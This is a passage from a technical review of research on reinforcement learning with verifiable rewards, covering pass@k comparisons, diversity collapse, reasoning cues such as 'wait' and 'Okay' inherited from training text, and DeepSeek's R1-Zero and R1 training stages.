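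Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's responses, and the distilled model scored well above the original at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. A network of this size can therefore learn to solve more problems than its base version does. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher. RL on a small model missed something that R1 had, but R1 also learned by RL, starting from a much larger base model, so it is unclear whether R1 got it from pretraining or from reward. R1's responses contain mathematical knowledge as well as ways of reasoning.

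Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained the same starting model on the same problems with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO led by 41 to 36 percent with one attempt, but supervised fine-tuning led by 67 to 55 percent with 256 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning solved at least as many problems as the starting model on all six benchmarks, while DAPO solved fewer on four. On the other two, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, DAPO solved only one and two more problems out of 30, respectively.

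Yue and colleagues attribute their results to the pretraining prior. Correct solutions are so rare among all possible texts that RL could hardly find any without a good starting model. But a response far from what that model usually writes is likely to be nonsense and earn no reward, so training stays close to what the model already writes. In a later conference talk, they stated their conclusion more cautiously, saying that RLVR in the open-source community "may not yet deliver" a discovery comparable to the original strategies that AlphaGo found in the game of Go. They also reported the same outcome in a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, a much more capable model from mid-2025.

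### Questions gained and lost

The total number of problems a model solves can stay the same even if it solves some new ones and fails some it used to solve, so Wu and colleagues compared results question by question. In the revised version of *The Invisible Leash*, a question counts as preserved if both versions of a model solve it at least once, as an expansion if only the trained version does, and as shrinkage if only the starting version does. Their main subject is ProRL, an unusually long RL run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on ProRL. Most models got between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts at each question, and OLMo got 256.

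| Trained model | Solved by both versions | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. If training had no effect, a question whose result changed would be equally likely to be lost or gained. ProRL lost 175 of the 223 questions whose results changed, which is far too lopsided to be chance. The differences for Phi4 and OLMo are small enough that chance could easily have produced them.

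The counts also make training look more one-sided than it was, because ProRL's starting model had already solved three-quarters of the questions, leaving fewer to gain. ProRL lost 6.8 percent of the questions its starting model had solved and gained 5.7 percent of those it had not. Some of the losses had little to do with reasoning. Of the 163 questions an earlier version of ProRL lost, 26 came from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall.

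For that earlier version, Wu and colleagues also plotted full curves on puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection that ProRL had used in training.

| Puzzle | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Most attempts tested | Starting model, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring (hard) | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph coloring (20 vertices) | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
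| arc_1d (transforming rows of digits) | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| boxnet (planning) | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

On hard graph coloring, training made rare successes reliable. On leg counting, ProRL scored 28 percent with one attempt and 30 percent with two, then did not improve with up to 1,024 attempts. Like the trained model in the example with 100 problems, it solved some questions almost every time and never solved the rest.

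ProRL kept its lead on three tasks: 20-vertex graph coloring, arc_1d and boxnet. Its lead on graph coloring may not last, because the starting model rose from 41 percent at 1,024 attempts to 90 percent at 4,096 and was still improving. On boxnet, both models had nearly stopped improving, and the starting model needed 16,384 attempts to match ProRL's result at about 512.

Wu and colleagues suggest that ProRL may have become better at combining steps that its starting model could already do separately. Other researchers have tested this possibility with procedures absent from the starting model. ProRL may also have become better at formatting its answers correctly. Boxnet requires a structured list, which the starting model often got wrong. Wu and colleagues repaired common formatting errors before scoring, so the simplest version of this explanation is unlikely, but they could not rule out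 that formatting contributed.

### Loss of variety

Gains can also disappear as training continues. Wu and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model with DAPO and tested it every 30 steps. On a set of olympiad problems, the number of gained questions fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. Pass@256 fell from 88 percent before training to 79.7 percent at the end.

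To measure variety, they sampled 32 responses per question and computed the entropy of the final answers, which is zero when all the answers agree and rises as the answers become more varied. For DAPO-32B, the average fell from 1.61 in the base model to 0.61 after training, equivalent to going from about five equally common answers to fewer than two. Part of this drop comes from improved accuracy, since a model that is right more often gives the same answer more often.

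Yet the model's choice of tokens became less predictable, with its average entropy per token rising from 0.18 to 0.29. ProRL's entropy also rose, but three other trained models became more predictable in both their tokens and their answers. A model can therefore vary its wording more while reaching fewer different answers, so uncertainty about the next token doesn't reliably show that it is trying different approaches.

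### Lucky answers

Varied answers help at large k even when the reasoning is bad. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would get 64 percent of the problems right at k = 1,024. A base model's guesses are better than random, and they are more varied than those of the same model after reinforcement learning.

To guard against lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues included programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test, and the curves crossed there too. They also read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved, those it got right less than 5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally get right without writing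 any reasoning. The base model then had a sound chain for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

It is hard to say what counts as sound reasoning, because a response can use a valid method and still reach the right answer partly by luck. One of the two base-model responses to AIME24 problems that Yue and colleagues published as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, and it arrives at the right answer, 73.

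Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts a response only if the answer is correct and a second language model approves the reasoning. They compared DAPO-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-pass@k for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to k = 1,024. Its advantage was small on two easier benchmarks, and it had none on Minerva.

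They also give a reason why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let s be the share of sampled chains that are sound, and let α and β be the chances that a sound chain and an unsound chain lead to the right answer. In a large GRPO group with a reward standard deviation of σ, the average advantage of a sound chain is

(1 − s)(α − β) / σ

This is positive whenever α is greater than β, so training makes sound chains more common. But the argument assumes that the group contains both successes and failures, so it does not apply to strategies that the model never samples.

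The evidence from CoT-pass@k depends on the judge. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues used, on 720 correct solutions and deliberately damaged copies of them.

| Version of the solution | Accepted by Wen and colleagues' judge | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
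| Original | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One wrong number in the middle of the reasoning | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Wrong final answer only | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 62% | 54% | 25% |

None of the judges detected the wrong number in the middle of the reasoning. Qwen3.6 and V4-Flash mostly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, and Wen and colleagues' judge accepted most wrong answers. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each planted error affected later steps, so some may have been harmless.

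As a judge, Qwen3.6 approved 62 percent of correct answers from Qwen2.5 models and 95 percent of those from newer models. CoT-pass@64 was on average 19.7 points below pass@64 for the older models and 4.1 points below for the newer ones. The lead that Wen and colleagues found could therefore reflect either better reasoning in the trained model or just tidier writing.

Human readers have been less suspicious of correct answers. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that a manual check of a random sample found valid reasoning behind most of them. Lucky answers probably inflate the base models' AIME scores at large k, but they cannot explain why the curves also cross in programming, or why pass@256 keeps falling on the same problems as training continues.

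### How much a zero proves

Counts of gained and lost problems count a problem as unsolved when every sample fails. But n failures in a row only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the success rate is below about 3/n, or about 1.2 percent for 256 samples.

If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5 percent, it has a 28 percent chance of failing in all 256 samples. If researchers evaluated the same model twice this way, there is a 40 percent chance that it would solve the problem in one evaluation but not the other. Some problems will therefore seem to become solvable or unsolvable after training even if training changed nothing.

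The number of successes helps separate real changes from noise. Suppose a model gets 0 of 256 attempts right before training and 1 of 256 after it. If the success rate had not changed, that one success would have been equally likely to fall in either batch, so it is little evidence of learning. If there were five successes in total, the chance that all five would fall in the second batch with an unchanged success rate is about 3 percent.

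### Overtraining

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, used this test to study why pass@256 falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems, going through the set 20 times with eight rollouts per problem.

If one of eight rollouts succeeds, we can estimate the model's success rate per rollout as 1/8. Its pass@256 is then 1 − (7/8)^256, which differs from 1 by about 10^−15. Further reward on that problem can make the model more reliable but cannot noticeably raise its pass@256. Each update also concentrates probability on the solutions that the model already samples most. Chen and colleagues call such updates overtraining with respect to pass@256 and find that they make up most of the updates in a standard run.

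One success in eight attempts gives only a rough estimate of p. A problem with a true success rate of 1 percent will occasionally be solved once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is 92 percent, which leaves some room to improve. But the general pattern is clear later in the run. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

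Chen and colleagues then looked for gains hidden by this decline. Their three hardest benchmarks contained 976 problems. The base model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts and never solved the other 265. After two passes, the model solved 70 of those 265. At the end of training, it solved 38 of the 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711.

The evidence for the losses is stronger than the evidence for the gains. Before training, the model had answered 32 of the 152 lost problems correctly at least five times each. After training, it answered only three of the 38 gained problems correctly that often, and with hundreds of problems in the test, chance alone could produce a few such cases. Still, some of the gains are probably real, and the net loss of 114 problems hides them, so a decline in pass@256 does not show that a model learned nothing new.

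An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this more directly. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Pass@256 fell when they updated the model only on problems with more successes, and it fell further as the number of successes increased.

This experiment gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average, so the model could learn even from groups in which every rollout failed. In GRPO, such groups contribute nothing to the update. Training made the sampled wrong responses less likely, which shifted probability to other responses, some of them correct. The model solved more problems because it repeated its usual mistakes less often, without first having to find a rare solution and reinforce it. Methods aimed at unsolved problems build on this idea.

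The study used one model with 7 billion parameters, one training set and one run per method. Each run used about 1.1 million rollouts, far fewer than R1-Zero or Beam, so the balance of gains and losses could differ in the largest runs.

### Pass@k and styles of reasoning

Like the reward in RLVR, pass@k depends only on answers. Training could change the method a model uses on every problem without changing pass@k, or raise pass@k just by reducing arithmetic errors.

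The losses are just as ambiguous. If a trained model never solves a problem that its base model solved once in a hundred attempts, it may have abandoned the method that worked, or it may still use that method but always make the same mistake.

Wu and colleagues came closer to measuring style when they tested how well ProRL and its starting model predicted solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. ProRL predicted these solutions less well than the starting model did on problems that only the starting model solved, and on those that neither solved. On the AIME24 problems that neither solved, ProRL's perplexity on Claude's solutions was 14.9, compared with 8.8 for the starting model. On the olympiad problems that only ProRL solved, its perplexity was lower, at 1.38 compared with 1.65.

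Training had therefore made ProRL write less like these other models, except on problems it had learned to solve. But perplexity also depends on vocabulary, notation and layout, so a model that only changed its phrasing could show the same increase. To find out whether reward changes how a model reasons, researchers have to look for particular habits, such as checking and backtracking, in its output before and after training.

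## Do reasoning habits come from reward or from training text?

Researchers credit reflection to reward more often than any other reasoning habit. DeepSeek said that R1-Zero's growing tendency to re-examine its steps emerged from RL. *SRPO* (2025) counted words such as "recheck", "wait" and "another way" while another model trained, found that they gradually became more common, and concluded that the model had developed an ability to verify its own work. But the counts would also rise if the model had already learned the habit from text and RL only made it more frequent.

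### Reflection before reward training

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1-Zero, already reflected before RL began. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) ran it on 500 competition problems and found a fair amount of self-reflection, including phrases such as "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". In another pretrained model, *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous reflection in only about 0.6 percent of responses. Even at that rate, about one in eleven groups of 16 rollouts would contain an example, so RL could easily find it.

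Base models can also reflect when prompted. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models at different points in pretraining a chain of thought that led to a wrong answer, followed by "Wait,". The models could often correct the mistake. Because the "Wait," was supplied, the test measures whether a model can reflect, not how often it would do so unprompted.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. Olmo-3-7B wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, which included worked reasoning from other models. The paper also examined 18 RL runs on base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. One model went from 10.8 to 91.4 percent and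 wrote the word four times in 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models trained on worked reasoning took up the word, although their base models lacked it.

The exception among the 18 runs started from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and RL raised the rate to about once in 3,400, mostly in places where the model corrected itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model had learned the habit from synthetic reasoning data in pretraining, but the developer's report neither confirms nor rules this out.

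RL can also remove a habit that a model has just learned from text. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with "Wait,", until it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word never appeared in 3 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 percent. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit, so RL might have removed the word by favoring shorter responses, but the word also disappeared when the limit was much higher.

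These results concern wording, and a model can check its work without writing "wait". The runs without the word may therefore have included checks that Kou and colleagues did not count. The training text is also not independent of reward, because some of Olmo-3's traces came from models such as QwQ, which had already been trained with RL.

### Two tokens that match a training run

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that the first two tokens of a response can switch on a whole set of these habits. They divide a response to a prompt x into an opening c and a continuation y:

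p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

RL could improve accuracy by making good openings more likely or by improving what follows them. To separate these two effects, Wang and colleagues wrote the opening themselves and let the unmodified base model continue.

They searched for good openings without using any correct answers. They listed the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the base model was most likely to write, averaged over 100 training problems. They then sampled 16 responses to each of 30 problems with each opening and chose the opening whose responses agreed most often on the final answer. For Olmo-3-7B, this was a period and a blank line, followed by "Okay". The period completes the last sentence of the prompt, which lacks one. When they later scored 500 openings against the correct answers, the best was only 1.1 points more accurate than the chosen one.

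The table shows the percentage of single responses that were correct for the base model, the same model with this opening, and a version that the developer trained with RL directly from the base model.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with fixed opening | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
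| AMC 23 (competition) | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 |

The fixed opening matched or beat RL on the first three benchmarks, but RL kept a clear lead on the harder competitions.

Part of the gain came from getting the base model to attempt a solution. With no fixed opening, it began 56 percent of its responses with a single line break, often followed directly by "Answer", and only a quarter of those responses were correct. The opening also affected how often the model used phrases such as "let me check", which appeared in 97 percent of responses that began with "Okay" but in 5 percent of those that began with "To". Extra length does not explain the improvement, because some other openings produced responses that were twice as long but less accurate than those with no fixed opening.

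To find what RL had changed, Wang and colleagues then fed the same responses to the base and trained models and compared the probabilities each gave to the next token. The differences were largest at the first two token positions and small afterwards. Over 300 steps of GRPO, the chance that Olmo-3-7B would begin with the chosen opening rose from 14 to 65 percent. For Qwen3-14B, whose best opening was "Alright,", it rose from 4 to 58 percent.

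When the base model continued openings written by the RL model, it scored 77.7 percent on MATH-500, slightly above the RL model's own 75.1 percent. When the RL model continued the base model's openings, it scored 43.7 percent, barely better than the base model alone. The second result is weaker evidence because the base model's openings ran to the first blank line, so some could already have contained a hasty answer.

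Changing the prompt gave a similar result. After RL, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model scored 89.7 percent with the prompt used in training but 54.3 percent with a differently worded one. Starting its responses to the second prompt with "Okay" raised the score to 92.4 percent, about the same as the 91.5 percent its base model reached with a fixed opening. Much of what RL taught this model was therefore to start its responses the right way after one particular prompt.

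### Making "chicken" a cue for reasoning

"Okay" opens 83 percent of the reasoning traces in Olmo-3's mid-training data, which could explain its effect. To test this, Wang and colleagues repeated a shortened mid-training run of 10 billion tokens with edited text. In one version, they replaced every "okay" with "chicken". In another, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. The figures are accuracy on MATH-500 in percent.

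| Fixed opening | Original text | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Okay" also placed before questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |

With the original text, a response that began with "Chicken" tended to drift into a made-up problem about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, the response continued with something like "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression", and solved the problem. In the last version, "Okay" made the model write a new question instead of answering the one it was given.

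This is causal evidence because the runs shared a starting checkpoint, training recipe, document order and random seed, so only the edited words differed. The effect of "Okay" did not depend on its ordinary meaning, since "chicken" could replace it. Wang and colleagues got the same pattern with other words and with a second model, SmolLM3-3B. They also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the training text, and the instruction "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well as "Think step by step".

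But the edits changed which word triggered the reasoning and left the traces in place, so they don't show how well the model would have reasoned without the traces. When Wang and colleagues raised the share of traces in SmolLM3's training text from 0.55 to 10 percent, the model's accuracy rose from 19.3 to 25.1 percent with "Okay" as the opening and from 5.4 to 9.5 percent with no fixed opening. The traces therefore seem to supply some of the reasoning skill as well as the cue that triggers it. They aren't the only source of the cue, since "Okay" already helped Olmo-3 before mid-training and still worked when the mid-training text no longer contained the word.

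The effect held in a run on the full 100 billion tokens, where the edit raised accuracy with the opening "Chicken" from 18.2 to 76.9 percent. Accuracy with no fixed opening also rose, from 46.7 to 58.2 percent, and it isn't clear why changing one word would do that.

This explanation accounts for less of what larger RL runs do. Wang and colleagues used about 154,000 rollouts in each of their RL runs, roughly 3 percent of R1-Zero's total, and they acknowledge that training in several stages may add abilities that no opening brings out. They also found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. This fits their view that cues are associations learned from particular data, but it also means the result may be strongest for models trained on many similar traces.

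### Which way of working takes over

Training text usually contains several ways of solving the same problem. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of text to study which of these ways RL amplifies. All the mixtures contained mathematical text, and most combined sets of solved problems, each in a recognizable format. The solutions in TinyGSM are short programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 are programs in another style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language.

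They then trained the models on GSM8K with PPO, an RL algorithm that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three formats was writing almost nothing but TinyGSM programs by the end of its first pass through the problems. Most of its accuracy gain came during that pass.

The format that took over was usually the most accurate one at the start, but not always. One model began with 62 percent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 percent in TinyGSM's, and RL made it switch to TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the resulting model began with a similar split. But it ended up writing almost only OpenMathInstruct1 programs, although TinyGSM programs had been more accurate, and overall accuracy fell.

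Model size also affected which format RL favored. During RL, a model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on all three sets, switched to ordinary language, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. RL can therefore favor a format that is neither the most common nor the most accurate at the start, though in each case the model had learned that format in pretraining.

In training, one format displaced the others, although an ideal update would have kept every format that produced correct answers. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the ordinary-language solutions at about the same accuracy, so the accuracy gain didn't require one format to displace the others.

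### Where in a response the alternatives disappear

If the opening determines so much of what follows, RL may lose alternative solutions mainly at the start of a response. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution, so they could measure how many of them a model finds in 320 attempts.

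They group solutions by what they call the entrance, meaning the first number and operation. Both examples have the entrance "4 ×". The chance of solving a puzzle through a given entrance is then

(chance of starting with that entrance) × (chance of finishing correctly from there)

Zhou and Li trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters using PPO. Between steps 50 and 275, its success rate on single attempts rose from 5.1 to 28.5 percent, but the percentage of all solutions it found fell from 33.7 to 11.1. A public series of models trained with GRPO showed the same trade-off.

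To locate the loss, they took valid solutions and measured how training had changed the probability of each token. Tokens up to the first operation became about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens became only about 1.3 times less likely. The model had become much less likely to start these solutions but could still follow them once started.

Zhou and Li confirmed this by starting the solution for the model, with text such as "Let me try: 4 *". At training step 275, the model finished correctly through the chosen entrance 21.2 percent of the time with this help and 1.8 percent without it. At training step 50, it had finished correctly 11.3 percent of the time with the same help, so training had made it better at completing solutions that it had become less likely to begin. Even for 28 entrances that it no longer used in any of 320 attempts, it succeeded about half the time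 when given the first step.

A problem can therefore be lost in repeated sampling, after hundreds of failed attempts, even though the trained model could solve it from a different first step. This is easiest to show in Countdown, where little work remains after the first operation. On ordinary mathematics problems, Zhou and Li had to use the first complete calculation as a substitute for the entrance. When they gave trained models first calculations that only the base models had found, the trained models reached the right answer 85 percent of the time on GSM8K and 71 percent on MATH-500. They also found that later mistakes matter more as solutions get longer.

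A model can stop using a whole strategy during RL. In one GSM8K problem, a baker plans to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than planned, drops 5 and has 110 left. The task is to find how many he baked last year. Of 59 correct responses from a Qwen2.5 base model, 10 worked backwards from 110. After RL, none of 64 did, and most set up an equation. Olmo-3, which had supervised fine-tuning and preference training before RL, kept both methods. This is one chosen example, but across six benchmarks the variety of Olmo-3's first calculations stayed nearly constant during RL while its accuracy rose. So RL does not always narrow a model's approaches, and earlier training seems to matter.

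### What reward adds to an inherited habit

Reward can still add something when a habit already appears in the training text. A model that checks its work in one response out of 170 has the habit but benefits little from it. Wang and colleagues had to find and supply the opening that made Olmo-3 reason well, whereas RL made the model start that way by itself.

Reward might also improve the timing of reasoning habits. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph, accuracy was about 70 percent, compared with 38 percent with no insertion. Inserting it in the third to sixth paragraph lowered accuracy to between 23 and 30 percent. Timing also matters for reflection, which helps most when something has gone wrong. Kou and colleagues gave Olmo-3 partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within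 the next two sentences.

| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After RL | 73.7% | 25.4% |

RL made the word a better signal of errors but also produced more false alarms. Supervised training on traces had some of the same effect. A version of Olmo-3 trained on traces before RL already distinguished errors better than the base model, and RL then changed this ability only slightly.

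*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that R1-Zero's more frequent reflection did not necessarily make its answers more accurate. Reward can also improve the content of reflections, at least when the training targets it. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) used GRPO to train models to write useful reflections on their failed attempts, and the reflection in its published example became much shorter and less repetitive. Such changes are difficult to measure. On 60 sentences from Olmo-3, human experts found that revisions had become more common during RL, but one of the two AI judges that Kou and colleagues tested gave the opposite result.

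The best evidence that RL did more than promote a good opening comes from the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, the RL version of Olmo-3-7B solved 35.2 percent of problems in one attempt, compared with 23.3 percent for the base model with its fixed opening. On MATH-500, the RL version mentioned alternative approaches in 71 percent of responses, compared with 56 percent. Small changes after the opening could explain both differences, since they add up over thousands of tokens. The RL version may have solved more AIME problems because it combined familiar habits more effectively, or just because it made fewer mistakes at each step.

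## How much must earlier training supply before reward works?

A developer who wants a model to check its work can fine-tune it on worked examples before RL, which is called a cold start, or add such examples to mid-training or pretraining, rather than rely on RL alone to produce the habit. How much of this training a model needs before reward works is partly an empirical question. DeepSeek's two models from January 2025 are a useful comparison because both started from the same base model and only one had a cold start.

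### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek used a template to prompt the model to reason between a pair of tags and then answer, and rewarded it for correct answers and for using the tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 with one attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

The model's starting accuracy helps explain why reinforcement learning worked without a cold start. If a model solves a problem 15.6 percent of the time, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success 93 percent of the time. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the pretraining text included so much mathematics and code that the base model had already seen many reasoning traces. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text, but some of the web pages it collected contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

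R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, partly because it mixed languages. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. After the cold start, it ran RL on reasoning problems. It then fine-tuned the model again on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them correct reasoning responses sampled from the model, and finished with more RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give percentage scores for each stage in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the report.

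| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after cold start | R1 after first RL stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics competition) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

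Training on a few thousand cold-start examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0 percent, about 70 percent of the improvement that R1-Zero got from 5.3 million rollouts. But the examples came from RL. DeepSeek sampled responses from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, and had another of its models rewrite them in a conversational style that human annotators had demonstrated. The cold start therefore passed on what RL had already strengthened in R1-Zero.

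It also doesn't seem to have raised the limit on what RL could achieve in mathematics. After its first RL stage, R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on both competitions. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per response late in training, twice R1's limit in that stage, and the reward for sticking to one language slightly reduced R1's performance.

Papers differ on the purpose of the cold start. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes two reasons from DeepSeek's report, readability and better performance than R1-Zero. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says it was meant to steady the early phase of RL. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* calls the motivation "primarily product-driven", since users prefer reasoning that resembles a person thinking aloud. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person,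 while R1 more often wrote "I". DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid style mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering, so R1's human-sounding reasoning is poor evidence of what reward alone produces.

Weaker models may need a cold start before they can begin RL. *R3S* (2026), which trains models to reason in several languages, used one only for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote poorly in the target languages. It trained two Qwen3 models with RL directly.

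### Habits that reward can build on

Models of the same size can respond very differently to the same RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, the number puzzle that Zhou and Li also used. Both started with similarly low scores and trained with PPO for 250 steps, with four rollouts per puzzle. From about step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60 percent accuracy and Llama at about 30 percent.

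Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to look for four habits in the responses: checking results, backtracking from a failing approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Using a larger Llama only partly made up the difference, and even a model with 70 billion parameters rarely backtracked.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned the models before RL on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The solutions showed backtracking, either alone or with other habits. After this priming, Llama improved with RL at least as much as Qwen had. Two control sets, one with empty chains of thought and one with placeholder text as long as the real solutions, left Llama at only about 30 to 35 percent, so longer responses alone were not enough.

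Priming worked about equally well when all the example answers were wrong. The examples didn't have to show Llama how to solve the puzzle, because RL could later select the attempts that succeeded. But a failed Countdown solution can still contain correct sums and a sensible search, so the content of the reasoning may have mattered.

When the priming examples showed all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. Late in its own training, Qwen also stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another. It was still searching, but someone counting explicit checks might have concluded that it had stopped checking.

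Priming on Countdown solutions might help only with Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text. Backtracking and checking were rare in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text. They selected documents that contained the four habits, had a Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After RL, this Llama matched Qwen. A control version, trained on the same amount of rewritten text with few of the habits, improved much less.

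This is good evidence that the habits caused most of the gap on Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues' suggestion that such habits are necessary for effective learning is harder to support. Backtracking is unusually valuable on Countdown because the problems suit trial and error. On ordinary mathematics problems, most of the base models that Kou and colleagues examined improved greatly with RL while almost never writing "wait", although they may have used different words when checking their work.

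### Problems just beyond the pretraining range

Gandhi and colleagues could change only the last part of Llama's pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they could control every stage of training.

A program generated each problem as a network of quantities that depend on one another, then described it in words. A problem might give the number of lions in a zoo, state that there are five more elephants than lions, and ask for the total. Solving it takes two operations, finding the number of elephants and adding the two numbers. The program could make the network larger, or describe the same network in terms of schools or a film festival. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer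 were right, so there is much less doubt about lucky answers than with results such as those on AIME.

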